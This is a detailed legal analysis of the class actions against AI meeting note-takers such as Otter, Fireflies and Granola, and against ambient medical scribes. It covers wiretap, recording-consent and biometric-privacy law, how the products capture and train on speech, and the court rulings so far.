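An Otter account holder can send a bot called Otter Notetaker to meetings on Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams. It joins as a participant and sends the conversation to Otter for transcription as people speak. If the host has no Otter account, the host gets a request to let the bot join and record. If the host has an account and has linked it to the meeting platform, the bot may join without anyone's approval at the time, even the host's. In either case, the other participants get no request and can't turn the bot off.

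The others in the meeting can see the bot among the participants. According to the complaint, Otter does not tell them that the company itself is receiving their words or how it will use them, and the bot gives no link to the privacy policy. Otter can email participants before a scheduled meeting to warn them about the recording, but only if the account holder has turned that setting on.

Otter's rival Read AI has a button that lets anyone in the meeting stop its recording. The plaintiff's lawyers treat Otter's lack of one as a sign that it intended to record people without their consent. That inference is weak, since a company may have ordinary commercial reasons to let only its customer control the product. But Read AI's button shows that Otter could offer one.

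The bot can also spread through an organization. *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes how one employee gives Otter access to a work account, sometimes with a single click. The bot then joins every meeting on that employee's calendar, including meetings the employee declined, and emails notes to the attendees, which prompts some of them to grant access too. If the employer later revokes access, Otter still has what it captured.

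### What Otter keeps and trains on

The four groups of plaintiffs later filed a joint complaint. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes their allegations that Otter collects screenshots and voiceprints as well as recordings and transcripts, and uses the voiceprints to identify speakers across meetings.

Otter discloses that it trains its models on meetings. Its September 2024 privacy policy, which Brewer's lawyers quoted, mentions training on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts, which "may contain Personal Information". The promise to remove identifying details therefore covers only the audio.

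The policy also mentions "explicit permission", which a user gives by ticking a box to let people at Otter or its contractors review particular recordings by hand. Michigan Public (2025), carrying an NPR report, described this as permission from users to train on their transcripts, but the policy's sentence doesn't make automated training depend on the box. A user can also tick it without asking anyone else in the meeting.

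Otter has not publicly explained how it de-identifies audio, and the plaintiffs doubt that the process works. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on de-identified clinical notes and then attacked it, with considerable success, to find out which notes were in its training data. The experiment used written notes, so it is limited evidence about speech recognition, but it shows that an attacker can learn something about a model's training data even after the names are removed.

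Otter keeps personal information "for as long as necessary to fulfill the purposes" set out in its policy. One of those purposes is training, which has no natural end. ZwillGen points out that readers have to connect two separate passages to work out that Otter may keep a conversation indefinitely.

### Justin Brewer's Zoom call

Justin Brewer, of San Jacinto, California, joined a Zoom meeting on February 24, 2025. Another participant used Otter to transcribe it. Brewer had no Otter account and has not opened one since.

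Brewer's complaint omits the subject of the call, the number of people present, and whether anyone mentioned the recording. He does not claim that he failed to notice the bot, although news reports described the recording as secret. He alleges that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, "as opposed to the Otter accountholder", would obtain and keep his words, and that no one told him Otter would train on them.

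This narrow wording is probably deliberate. Someone who sees a note-taker in the attendee list and keeps talking may have consented to a colleague's transcript. That consent would not necessarily defeat Brewer's claim, because the judges in *Javier* and *Busby* held that a person can consent to recording by the other party without consenting to a vendor's own use.

Brewer sued on August 15, 2025, well within CIPA's one-year limit. He wants to represent everyone in the country whose meetings Otter has transcribed since August 2023, except account holders and hosts who authorized the bot. He also proposes a California group that goes back to August 2021. Many people in that group would be too late for a CIPA claim unless the one-year limit runs from when they learned, or should have learned, what Otter was doing.

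### From four suits to one ruling

The other three suits followed within weeks. Jasper and Michael Walker sued on August 26 under Illinois's biometric privacy law, on behalf of everyone whose voiceprint Otter had collected in that state over five years (Bloomberg Law, *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection*, 2025). The court combined the four suits as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* on October 22, 2025 (Levine, *Otter.ai Privacy Class Action*, 2026). The case is before Judge Eumi Lee in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

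Otter asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. In March 2026 the plaintiffs replied with more serious examples than Brewer's call. MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026) mentions job interviews and medical consultations that Otter allegedly recorded after participants had tried to disable the bot.

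At the August 3 hearing, Lee said she was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs lacked standing (Miller, 2026, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*). She ruled ten days later, finding a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* had lost on standing a month earlier because they could not say what Gemini had read, a difficulty that people whose meetings Otter transcribed do not have.

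John O'Connell, a consultant to wealth-management firms, gives the most detailed account of her reasons in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Goes ahead | Otter may have had a tortious purpose, which would cancel the account holder's consent |
| CIPA | The core claim goes ahead for every California plaintiff | Otter kept the conversations and used them to train its own models, so it plausibly acted as an outsider |
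| Illinois biometric privacy law | Goes ahead | The plaintiffs adequately alleged that Otter captured voiceprints |
| Federal and California computer-access laws | Dismissed | The plaintiffs had no loss of the kind these laws recognize |
| Invasion of privacy | Goes ahead for one plaintiff only | She or he described a call with a medical provider, while others just called their conversations "sensitive" |

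Lee allowed the plaintiffs to amend most of the claims she dismissed.

Otter's argument that it merely served the host did not defeat the CIPA claim. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that Lee relied on allegations that Otter used the conversations commercially, including to develop machine-learning models. Those allegations satisfy the extension test, so the plaintiffs did not need the broader capability test. A note-taking company that never trained on its customers' meetings could still distinguish its case from Otter's.

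The plaintiffs kept their CIPA claims even though their privacy claims were too vague. O'Connell describes the surviving claim as one about learning the contents of a communication without consent, which matches section 631, and that section does not require the conversation to be confidential. Section 632 does, so a plaintiff who relies on it will have to explain why people in a meeting with a visible note-taking bot could reasonably expect that nothing was recording them.

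The computer-access claims were weak from the start. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, and it defines loss by costs such as investigating a break-in or restoring data. Brewer counted his lost control over his personal data toward that sum, but a person whose laptop works as it did before the meeting has nothing to repair.

The order does not establish that all-party consent laws apply to Otter's customers, as O'Connell tells financial firms it does. Lee decided only that the allegations against Otter were plausible, and no customer is a defendant. A customer's risk comes from the statute itself, because section 632 applies to participants who record and the fourth clause of section 631 applies to anyone who helps a wiretapper.

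The ruling is also hard to apply to chatbots, which plaintiffs have begun to challenge under CIPA. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, finds both clues and complications in it for the cases over ChatGPT and Grok. One difference is that chatbot users talk directly to the company's software, while Brewer was talking to other people.

### Is training on speech a separate wrong?

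The account holder's consent satisfies the Wiretap Act's one-party rule but does not defeat the California claim. For the federal claim, the plaintiffs therefore rely on the crime-tort exception, which would make that consent ineffective.

Bleicher and Landis explain that the crime or tort has to be independent of the interception. Taping a call in order to blackmail the other speaker meets this requirement because blackmail is a separate crime. Someone who secretly tapes a call in California with no further wrong in mind has broken California law, but the taping itself doesn't count as the independent crime. If it did, the federal one-party rule would become an all-party rule in every state with an all-party law.

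Brewer answers that Otter records the meeting and then takes the participants' speech to train its models for profit. He says the taking is a wrong in itself, and calls it conversion (the tort of treating someone else's property as one's own), intrusion and computer misuse.

The day before Lee ruled, Barnes & Thornburg was skeptical of this kind of argument in a newer suit against Granola, whose software adds no bot to the meeting. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, requires a purpose other than the interception, and the firm thinks the torts in the Granola complaint amount to the recording itself. The same objection applies to Otter. If the federal claim failed, the plaintiffs would have to rely on state statutes, and a nationwide class would be much harder to form.

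The objection is stronger against some of Brewer's torts than against others. Intrusion is complete once someone listens in, so later training on the recording adds little to it. Conversion does happen later, but Brewer would have to show that people own what they say in a meeting and that a company deprives them of it by copying it. The computer-misuse theory is much weaker since Lee dismissed the claims based on it. The Granola plaintiffs have an even harder task if they rely on CIPA, because they argue that Granola's violation of CIPA itself defeats the user's consent.

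The Illinois claim may give the plaintiffs a better argument. Otter would have to capture the audio before it could build a voiceprint, and building one without permission violates the Illinois statute for a reason separate from the recording itself. It is uncertain whether violating that statute counts as a crime or tort for this purpose, and the argument would help only people the statute protects.

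Even if the plaintiffs identify a separate tort, they must also show that Otter recorded the conversations in order to commit it. Otter can argue that it wanted to sell transcripts and improve its software, and that neither aim is wrongful. The judge in *Lisota* similarly called training incidental to a phone company's service, although she was applying a different exception. According to O'Connell, Lee found the tortious purpose plausible, but the plaintiffs will need evidence for it later. The federal claim looks like the weaker of the two wiretap claims.

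The exception, which cancels a party's consent, may not matter in some meetings. Barnes & Thornburg say the bot can attend a meeting that the account holder has declined. In that case, the account holder is not a party to the conversation and cannot consent on a party's behalf. Unless the host or someone else present agreed to the bot, no party has consented.

### Leaving the account holder to ask

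Otter's privacy policy asks account holders to "please make sure" they have "the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and others before sharing those people's information. In Brewer's view, Otter is outsourcing its legal duties to its customers.

The arrangement is arguably reasonable because the account holder is usually in the meeting, knows who else is there and can ask them in a few seconds. Otter has no relationship with the others before the bot arrives. Federal judge James Donato accepted a similar argument in a case about people without Facebook accounts who appeared in other users' photos. He found it absurd to expect Facebook to collect informed consent from all of them, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy claims proceed against Meta and Google*. But the Ninth Circuit later decided the case on another ground. The comparison is also imperfect because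 Otter's bot is in the same meeting as the people it records, whereas Facebook had no way to reach a stranger in a photograph.

The plaintiffs object that the duty is easy to miss because it is in a policy that few participants see. Even a conscientious account holder would have trouble getting consent to training, because they would have to explain how Otter de-identifies audio and how long it keeps a transcript, and Otter's policy doesn't make either clear. The bot also records without waiting for consent, whether or not the account holder has asked for it, and the email that could warn people in advance is off by default.

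The clause may help Otter in a dispute with a customer who ignored it, but it can't supply the consent of someone nobody asked. UC Today reports that Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, has described the case as a test of the "single-consent" model, in which the host agrees for everyone, and considers that model precarious in all-party states. If a company depends on other people's consent, ZwillGen advises it to obtain that consent itself or to design the product so that nobody can use it without that consent.

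The University of Washington, Chapman University and the University of California, Riverside have banned Read AI from their Zoom and Teams meetings. Brewer's lawyers hold up Read AI as the better example, but its stop button was evidently not enough for these universities.

### The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act

Illinois has regulated biometric data separately from recording since 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and hand and face geometry, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*. The act does not cover ordinary photographs or signatures.

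Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must obtain a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Otter's promise to keep data "as long as necessary" fits poorly with this fixed deadline.

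BIPA's notice and release requirements are stricter than those in most recording laws. A host in California who announces the recording at the start of a meeting can probably record it lawfully. The same announcement in Illinois would not satisfy BIPA, which requires both the notice and the release to be in writing.

People can sue without proving financial loss. They can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, which greatly increased the possible damages. In August 2024 the legislature limited a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written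 release, so a participant could sign on screen before a meeting.

Suppose a bot takes one person's voiceprint at a weekly meeting for a year. At the rate for negligent violations, that person could have claimed $52,000 under the 2023 ruling and can claim $1,000 under the amendment. The total can still be large for a popular product. In a case over Amazon's Alexa, a federal judge certified a class that may include more than a million people in Illinois, which would come to over $1 billion even at $1,000 each.

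### The suits against Fireflies.ai

*Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp.*, dated December 18, 2025, is in the federal court for the Central District of Illinois. The plaintiff says that Fireflies' speaker-recognition feature creates voiceprints of meeting participants who never agreed to it. *Parrinello v. Fireflies.AI Corp.* followed in 2026, and Barnes & Thornburg describe it as a separate action in the Northern District of California. UC Today counts two BIPA class actions against Fireflies in Illinois. Neither court had ruled on the merits by mid-August 2026.

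BIPA lets the Illinois plaintiffs avoid most of the questions that make the Otter case difficult. They don't have to show that Fireflies was an outsider to the conversation or that anyone expected it to be confidential, and the host's consent is no defense to a claim by someone else. But they do have to show that Fireflies made a voiceprint, not just a recording of a voice.

### Does telling speakers apart require a voiceprint?

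A transcription service can name the speakers in a transcript without analyzing their voices if the meeting platform supplies separate audio for each account. This method fails when several people share a microphone in a conference room.

The software then has to tell speakers apart by their voices. Typically it cuts the audio into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and groups the pieces whose numbers are similar. Speakers may appear in the transcript only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and the company can delete the numbers when the meeting ends. If it instead stores them with a name and compares them with the voices in later meetings, it can recognize a returning speaker. The stored numbers are then a voiceprint in the ordinary sense, and the plaintiffs say Otter stores and uses them this way.

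It is harder to say whether temporarily grouping speech by speaker creates a biometric identifier. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* warns that software may create one whenever it attributes speech to a particular person. The label "Speaker 2" does not yet identify a particular person, but the numbers behind it are of the same general kind that voice-recognition systems use to identify people, and someone who kept them could compare them with a named sample.

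In *Zellmer*, the case about strangers in Facebook photos, the Ninth Circuit approved the view that BIPA applies to a company that could identify people from its scans, even if it never does. Facebook won because the "face signatures" it made of people without accounts could not identify anyone, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in a later case. The test therefore favors a note-taking company that can prove its numbers cannot identify anyone after the meeting, but merely promising not to use them does not help.

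A lawsuit over Apple's Siri could make the act apply much more broadly. In certifying a class of Siri users, an Illinois state court accepted as plausible that ordinary speech recognition always produces numbers capable of identifying the speaker, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). If the plaintiffs prove this, a company might need a written release just to turn speech into text, even without speaker labels. That would be surprising, because speech recognition is designed to ignore differences between voices to find the words. Some trace of the speaker may still remain in the numbers, but whether it is enough to identify someone has to be settled by evidence.

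### Two rulings on Meta and voiceprints

In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, an Illinois woman who used audio features on Facebook and Messenger accused Meta of taking her voiceprint. Meta replied that it had "mere voice recordings" and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston, who also decided *Taylor*, refused to rule for Meta in May 2026. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she found a genuine dispute over whether Meta could identify the woman from her recordings.

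Illston took the same approach earlier in the case, holding that the plaintiff needed to allege only that Meta had become capable of identifying her, Courthouse News reported. The May ruling carries more weight than one on a motion to dismiss because both sides had gathered evidence by then. It suggests that a company like Fireflies may not be able to end a BIPA case early by showing that it never looked anyone up.

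Meta won the other case, *Robinson v. Meta*, on September 15, 2026. Nicholas Robinson, a Californian, sued under an anti-hacking law, saying that Meta had collected his voiceprint when he made a call on Messenger. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit because Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Breyer did not have to apply BIPA's requirement of a written release. The separate case under Illinois law continues (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*).

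Otter could try the same defense against its account holders, who accepted its terms when they signed up. The defense would not work against Brewer, who never accepted the terms, and his proposed classes exclude account holders.

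## Granola: transcription that other participants cannot see

Otter's bot appears in the list of participants, but Granola's app doesn't, because it captures sound from one user's computer and never joins the meeting. Chris Pedregal and Sam Stephenson launched the app in May 2024, and a funding round in March 2026 valued their company at about $1.5 billion, according to a complaint summarized in PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*. The plaintiff had never used the app. Unlike the suits against Otter, her case raises the question of whether software has "recorded" a conversation if it keeps a transcript but no audio.

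### How the app captures a meeting

A user starts the app by clicking a meeting notification or opening a note. If they open the note early, transcription begins by itself at the scheduled time. Granola describes the rest of the process on its help pages:

1. The desktop app takes the user's own voice from the microphone.
2. It takes everyone else's voice from the system audio, which is whatever the computer is playing.
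3. It sends both streams, live, to an outside transcription company. Granola's *Security, privacy, and how it all works* gives Deepgram and Assembly as examples.
4. The text appears in a panel on the user's screen while the meeting continues.
5. Afterwards, a language model turns the transcript into notes.

Granola captures audio without using the meeting platform, so it works with almost any calling program. It can't separate one program's sound from another's, so music playing on the computer ends up in the transcript. It identifies speakers by their display names from Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams, or else labels them "Me" and "Them". Neither method needs a voiceprint, which may explain why Granola's accuser has not brought the biometric claims that Fireflies faces. The phone app, which is for in-person conversations, distinguishes people as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", which probably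 involves comparing their voices.

The app normally stops transcribing when it detects the end of the call. Granola warns that this can fail on unscheduled calls. If the microphone keeps picking up sound after the user hangs up, the app may continue to transcribe.

### Optional notices and default training

Other participants get no notice that Granola is transcribing unless the user or an administrator sets one up. The app can post a message in the meeting chat when transcription starts, and it can display a "watermark", a small badge, on the user's video. Barnes & Thornburg note that both are off by default. According to Granola's *For individuals*, the chat message requires a browser extension for Google Meet, and the watermark requires the user to install a virtual camera and select it in the meeting app. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can require the notices across a whole workspace.

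Granola also has a calendar add-on that shows invitees a page about the transcription before they click to join. Of the three, this provides the best evidence of consent, because people see the page before anyone speaks. The chat message arrives only after transcription has begun, and someone who dials in by phone won't see it.

In *Why Granola doesn't use a bot*, Pedregal and Stephenson write that they never seriously considered a bot, which can't attend in-person conversations and which they found "incredibly awkward". They acknowledge that other participants can't see the app, and say that it reminds users to ask permission each time they start taking notes. Pedregal told Platformer, in *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss*, that hiding the app was never the aim. He blamed the video platforms, which give outside developers no way to ask everyone in a meeting for consent.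 The virtual camera suggests he has a point, but Granola could still make users confirm in its own app that everyone has agreed before transcription starts.

Granola's *Security, privacy & data FAQs* says the company may use anonymized data from Basic and Business users to improve its own models unless they turn the setting off. Each Business user has to do this individually. On the Enterprise plan, training is off by default. Granola's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says the training data comes from people who have "opted in", which evidently includes users who have never changed the setting. Granola does not let OpenAI or Anthropic train on the data, and it acknowledges that nobody can extract particular data from a model once training is complete. Other people in the meeting may not have a Granola account, in which case they have no setting to change.

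### What Granola means by not recording

Granola states on its help page that it "doesn't record or save audio or video from your meetings". The founders wanted the product to feel like a notepad rather than a recorder. Pedregal told Platformer that they first planned to delete the transcripts too, but kept them so that users could regenerate their notes. The company is now considering deleting transcripts automatically after some time.

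Granola's other pages are less absolute. Its privacy policy refers to "recordings" that it captures to make a transcript and then discards. *How transcription works on iPhone* says the app "temporarily caches audio during the meeting" and deletes it when transcription is complete. For health-care customers, the policy allows Granola to hold raw audio for as long as it reasonably needs to produce the final note. These statements are consistent if "record" means "keep for later". However, section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act does not require a recording to be kept for any minimum time before the section applies.

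### *Chamberlain v. Granola*

Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, sued Granola, Inc. and its British affiliate, Granola Labs Ltd., on July 30, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. She alleges that another participant's copy of the app captured her calls on Microsoft Teams, Zoom or both, as Saladrigas and colleagues report. She makes seven claims:

- intrusion upon seclusion, the common-law privacy tort;
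- violation of the federal Wiretap Act;
- wiretapping under section 631 of CIPA;
- recording a confidential communication under section 632;
- violation of California's computer-access law;
- violation of its Unfair Competition Law;
- unjust enrichment.

Chamberlain proposes a California subclass and a nationwide class of everyone whose communications Granola recorded, which she thinks includes millions of people. The computer-access claim looks weak because Judge Eumi Lee dismissed similar claims against Otter two weeks after Chamberlain sued.

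Chamberlain's lawyers rely heavily on Granola's advertising. Granola told prospective customers on its website, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to PPC Land, the complaint also cites Granola's argument that visible bots change how people behave in interviews and client calls, so the best assistant is one that stays unannounced. This is hard to reconcile with Pedregal's account of invisibility as a side effect. The advertising helps Chamberlain show that the lack of notice was the company's choice, not one careless user's omission. It doesn't prove that Granola wanted its customers to break the law, because in most states a participant may transcribe a conversation without telling anyone.

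The complaint also compares Granola with rivals. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI Meeting Tools Face Wiretapping Wake-Up Call* (2026) mentions tools that announce their presence or let participants remove them. These tools show that Granola had alternatives, but not that the law required it to use one.

As of early August, PPC Land had found no public response from Granola. Bleicher and Landis, who reviewed the case on October 22, mention neither a response nor a ruling.

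### Is live transcription "interception"?

Under the Wiretap Act, acquiring a communication's contents counts as interception, even if no one keeps them. Someone who listens to a tapped line and writes nothing down has still intercepted the call, so discarding the audio gives Granola little protection under the Act.

Granola could also argue that it intercepts nothing, because the other speakers' words have already reached the user's computer when the app picks them up. But the app acquires the words as the computer plays them, normally while the speaker is still talking, which fits the usual requirement that interception happen during the communication. The *Otter* ruling doesn't settle this point, because Otter's bot receives the conversation as a participant in the meeting. Granola's stronger defense under federal law is its user's consent.

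### Is it "reading" under section 631?

The lack of stored audio doesn't help Granola under section 631 either, because the section forbids an outsider from reading, or trying to learn, a communication's "contents or meaning". In *Ribas v. Clark*, the friend was potentially liable just for listening in on the extension. The section also applies while someone is receiving a communication, which weakens the argument that the words had already arrived.

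Granola's better argument comes from *Torres*, in which software that captured data without interpreting it did not "read" anything in transit. Granola could separate the live step, which turns sounds into words and is arguably mechanical, from the interpretation, which happens after the meeting, when nothing is in transit. Chamberlain can reply that the statute covers "contents" as well as "meaning", and that a transcript is the contents. The app also has a chat bar, and if a user asks it about the discussion during the meeting, a language model has to interpret the conversation while people are still talking.

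Chamberlain's interpretation seems stronger, and Judge Lee let a similar claim over live transcription proceed against Otter. But she was assessing only the allegations, and no court appears to have decided, on evidence, whether transcription without live analysis counts as reading.

Part of this problem arises because Granola chose to keep no audio, so the app has to transcribe the words as they arrive. Storing the audio and transcribing it later might avoid section 631, but it would plainly be recording under section 632.

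### Is it "recording" or "eavesdropping" under section 632?

Section 632 applies to anyone who uses an electronic "amplifying or recording device" to "eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential communication without everyone's consent. It matters most to Granola's users because it covers participants as well as outsiders.

Granola can argue that a recording device in 1967 was a machine that stored sound, whereas a transcript is text that loses the speaker's tone and may get the words wrong. CIPA is also a criminal statute, and courts tend to resolve real doubt about such statutes in the defendant's favor.

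Chamberlain can answer that "record" also means to set something down in writing, as a court reporter does. The app is electronic, and it produces a word-for-word account with names attached. She can add that software must hold sound at least briefly to transcribe it. Someone who taped a call and erased the tape that evening would still have recorded it. This second argument is strongest against the iPhone app, which holds audio during the meeting. But that app can't capture Zoom or Teams calls, so Chamberlain's case presumably concerns the desktop app, which Granola doesn't describe as holding audio this way.

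She may have a stronger argument based on the word "eavesdrop", which doesn't imply keeping anything. A laptop can record, so on a literal reading Granola used a recording device to eavesdrop even if it saved no sound. That reading applies more naturally to the company than to its user, because people don't ordinarily eavesdrop on their own conversations. It's also unclear whether software can eavesdrop when no person is listening. Congress amended the Wiretap Act to address this, but section 632 has no equivalent wording.

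The rulings in *Taylor* and *Busby* leave these questions open because the plaintiffs alleged that the vendors had recorded their calls. If a court decides that a transcript without audio is not a recording, a user who secretly transcribes a confidential meeting will probably not be liable under section 632, but could still be liable for helping a vendor violate section 631.

### Why typing notes by hand is different

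A participant can type notes throughout a meeting without asking anyone. They hear words addressed to them, and the keyboard takes in only what they choose to enter. Granola's founders invite the comparison by calling their product "a notepad that writes itself". Suppose a participant in a confidential online meeting, with everyone in California, does each of the following without telling the others:

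| Method | Section 631 | Section 632 |
|---|---|---|
| Types notes | Lawful | Lawful |
| Tapes the meeting on their own recorder | Lawful under *Rogers v. Ulrich* | Unlawful |
| Runs software that transcribes entirely on their own computer and keeps no audio | Probably lawful | Undecided |
| Uses a vendor that transcribes live, keeps no audio and doesn't train on the transcript | Depends on whether the court applies the extension test or the capability test | Undecided |
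| Uses a vendor that transcribes live, keeps no audio and trains on the transcript | Probably unlawful | Undecided |

These results don't depend on how complete the record is. A participant who knows shorthand may take down every word, while one who tapes thirty seconds of a confidential call without everyone's consent violates section 632. But unlike a person taking notes by hand, software can capture what its user doesn't hear, and then the user's consent may not count. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a meeting that Ms. Waninger left early. Fireflies later sent her a transcript that included the discussion after she left, in which someone hoped that a replacement candidate would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination. If a Granola user hangs up and leaves the room, and the app keeps transcribing two colleagues there, the user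 is no longer a party to the conversation. If neither colleague has consented, even the federal one-party rule gives no protection.

The vendor's access matters more under section 631. Unlike a participant who types notes, one who uses Granola sends everyone's voice to an outside transcription provider, much as the woman in *Ribas* let her friend listen. The founders describe the app as "running locally", which is true of the capture but not of the transcription. If the software did all its processing on the laptop and sent nothing out, no outsider would be involved.

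Whether the vendor trains on the transcript is decisive only under the extension test, which depends on whether the vendor uses the conversation for itself. Under that test, secretly transcribing a meeting could be lawful for an Enterprise customer and unlawful for someone on the Basic plan, though the other speakers have no way of knowing which plan the user has. The capability test mostly removes this difference between plans, because it treats a vendor that could train on a transcript as an outsider even if a setting prevents training. Training makes no difference under Section 632, which doesn't depend on what anyone does with a recording.

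### What the lack of notice changes

If the other participants had notice of a recording, the recorder can argue under section 632 that they consented by staying and that the conversation was no longer confidential. Otter can try both defenses because its bot appears in the attendee list. Granola can't if its user didn't tell the others, because they can't consent to transcription they have no way of noticing. Barnes & Thornburg add that the other participants lose the chance to object or leave.

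Granola's remaining argument would be that people now expect transcription anyway. Pedregal thinks work meetings will probably reach the point where "you ask not to be transcribed". If people generally came to expect transcription, fewer meetings would count as confidential under section 632. That expectation is not obviously general yet, and the court in *Kearney* did not accept a similar argument from the brokers.

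Some users give notice, which could help Granola resist a class action. Pedregal told Platformer that companies adopting the app tend to want the watermark on. If some users turned it on, others mentioned the app aloud and the rest did neither, a court might have to examine consent separately for each meeting. Chamberlain can use the advertising as evidence that most participants saw nothing, but it can't show what happened in a particular call.

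Secrecy helps Chamberlain's federal claim much less, because the user's consent protects Granola unless the crime-tort exception applies, and Barnes & Thornburg doubts that it does. Without the federal claim, she would depend mainly on California statutes, although she lives in Florida. *Kearney* applied California law to protect people speaking in California, so she would need some other link to the state, such as a participant who was there. In the complaint, she points to Granola's San Francisco office. Florida has its own all-party consent law, but she bases none of her seven claims on it. A Californian could join the suit to represent the subclass, but that would not give people in other states a claim under California law.

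## Ambient scribes in the doctor's office

An ambient scribe is an AI tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. It is easier to show that recording-consent law applies to a scribe than to Otter or Granola. A patient describing symptoms in an exam room almost certainly has the expectation of privacy that section 632 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act requires, and a tool that stores the audio is clearly recording. The disputes are mostly about whether the patient consented and how much the consent covered.

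### What happens during a visit

The clinician starts an app on a phone or tablet when the visit begins. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed against two California health systems, describes this process for Abridge, a scribe from a Pittsburgh company. According to the complaint, the app records everything the doctor and patient say and sends the audio to outside servers, where software transcribes it and drafts a structured note. The clinic then adds the note to its electronic health record. The firm also alleges, more tentatively, that people outside the clinic may have access to recordings for troubleshooting, quality checks or "model improvement".

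*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 family doctors around Toronto. Because the software works only from sound, one doctor has to ask patients who point at a sore spot to say where it is. Another doctor's scribe turned a passing mention of heartburn into the primary diagnosis. One man's note included his remark that his wife's leg hurt too. Under an all-party rule, a spouse who joins the conversation also has to agree to the recording.

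How long the audio is kept depends on the product and the contract. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) quote a New York internist who learned that the data would be stored for up to a year while the product team studied transcripts to improve the technology. In the Swedish clinics described in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, patients are told that the tool transcribes live and stores no audio, and that they may decline.

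Adoption is uneven. Kaiser Permanente's evaluation of its scribes in California covered more than 2.5 million uses. About a quarter of the providers at Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio used a scribe in 2025, according to a local television report cited by Van Alstin (2026) in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) found that doctors in Stanford's emergency department used a scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 encounters. These figures measure different things at single institutions, so they can't be combined to estimate the national share of clinicians who use scribes.

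### Why HIPAA does not settle the question

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets a clinic share patient information for treatment, payment and its own operations without the patient's authorization. A vendor may receive the information for these purposes if it signs a contract limiting what it does with the data. Drafting notes fits easily within these purposes, but training a general product on the recordings fits less well because it benefits the vendor. However, the contract may let the vendor remove identifying details first, and HIPAA doesn't cover properly de-identified data.

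Recording law applies earlier, when the clinician turns on the app. HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force, so a California clinic needs the patient's consent to record even if it then handles the recording as HIPAA requires. In a one-party state, the clinician's own consent is normally enough.

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act also generally requires a provider to get a patient's authorization before disclosing medical information. A patient can recover $1,000 for a negligent release without proving any loss. Potter Handy's complaint quotes the authorization rule but not the exceptions that follow it, one of which covers companies that process medical data or provide administrative services for a provider. A scribe vendor that only writes notes has a good argument that it qualifies. The claim is stronger against a clinic whose vendor also uses the recordings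 for its own purposes.

### Jose Saucedo's medical notes

Jose Saucedo had an appointment in July 2025 at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego. Its owner, Sharp HealthCare, had started using the AI scribe Abridge that April. Saucedo didn't learn that the visit had been recorded until he read the notes from it. He sued Sharp in San Diego County Superior Court in late November, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

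Saucedo's complaint alleges that Sharp never told patients about the recording or gave them a chance to refuse. It also alleges that Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts saying they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", as de Marco reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). When Saucedo contacted the clinic, it allegedly apologized, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

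The allegation about the chart entries may be the most damaging. A clinic that asks for consent aloud usually has little proof beyond a line in the note. If software adds that line automatically, the line is poor evidence that any particular patient agreed, even for patients who did. Saucedo still has to show that clinicians failed to ask, because an automatic line can be true most of the time.

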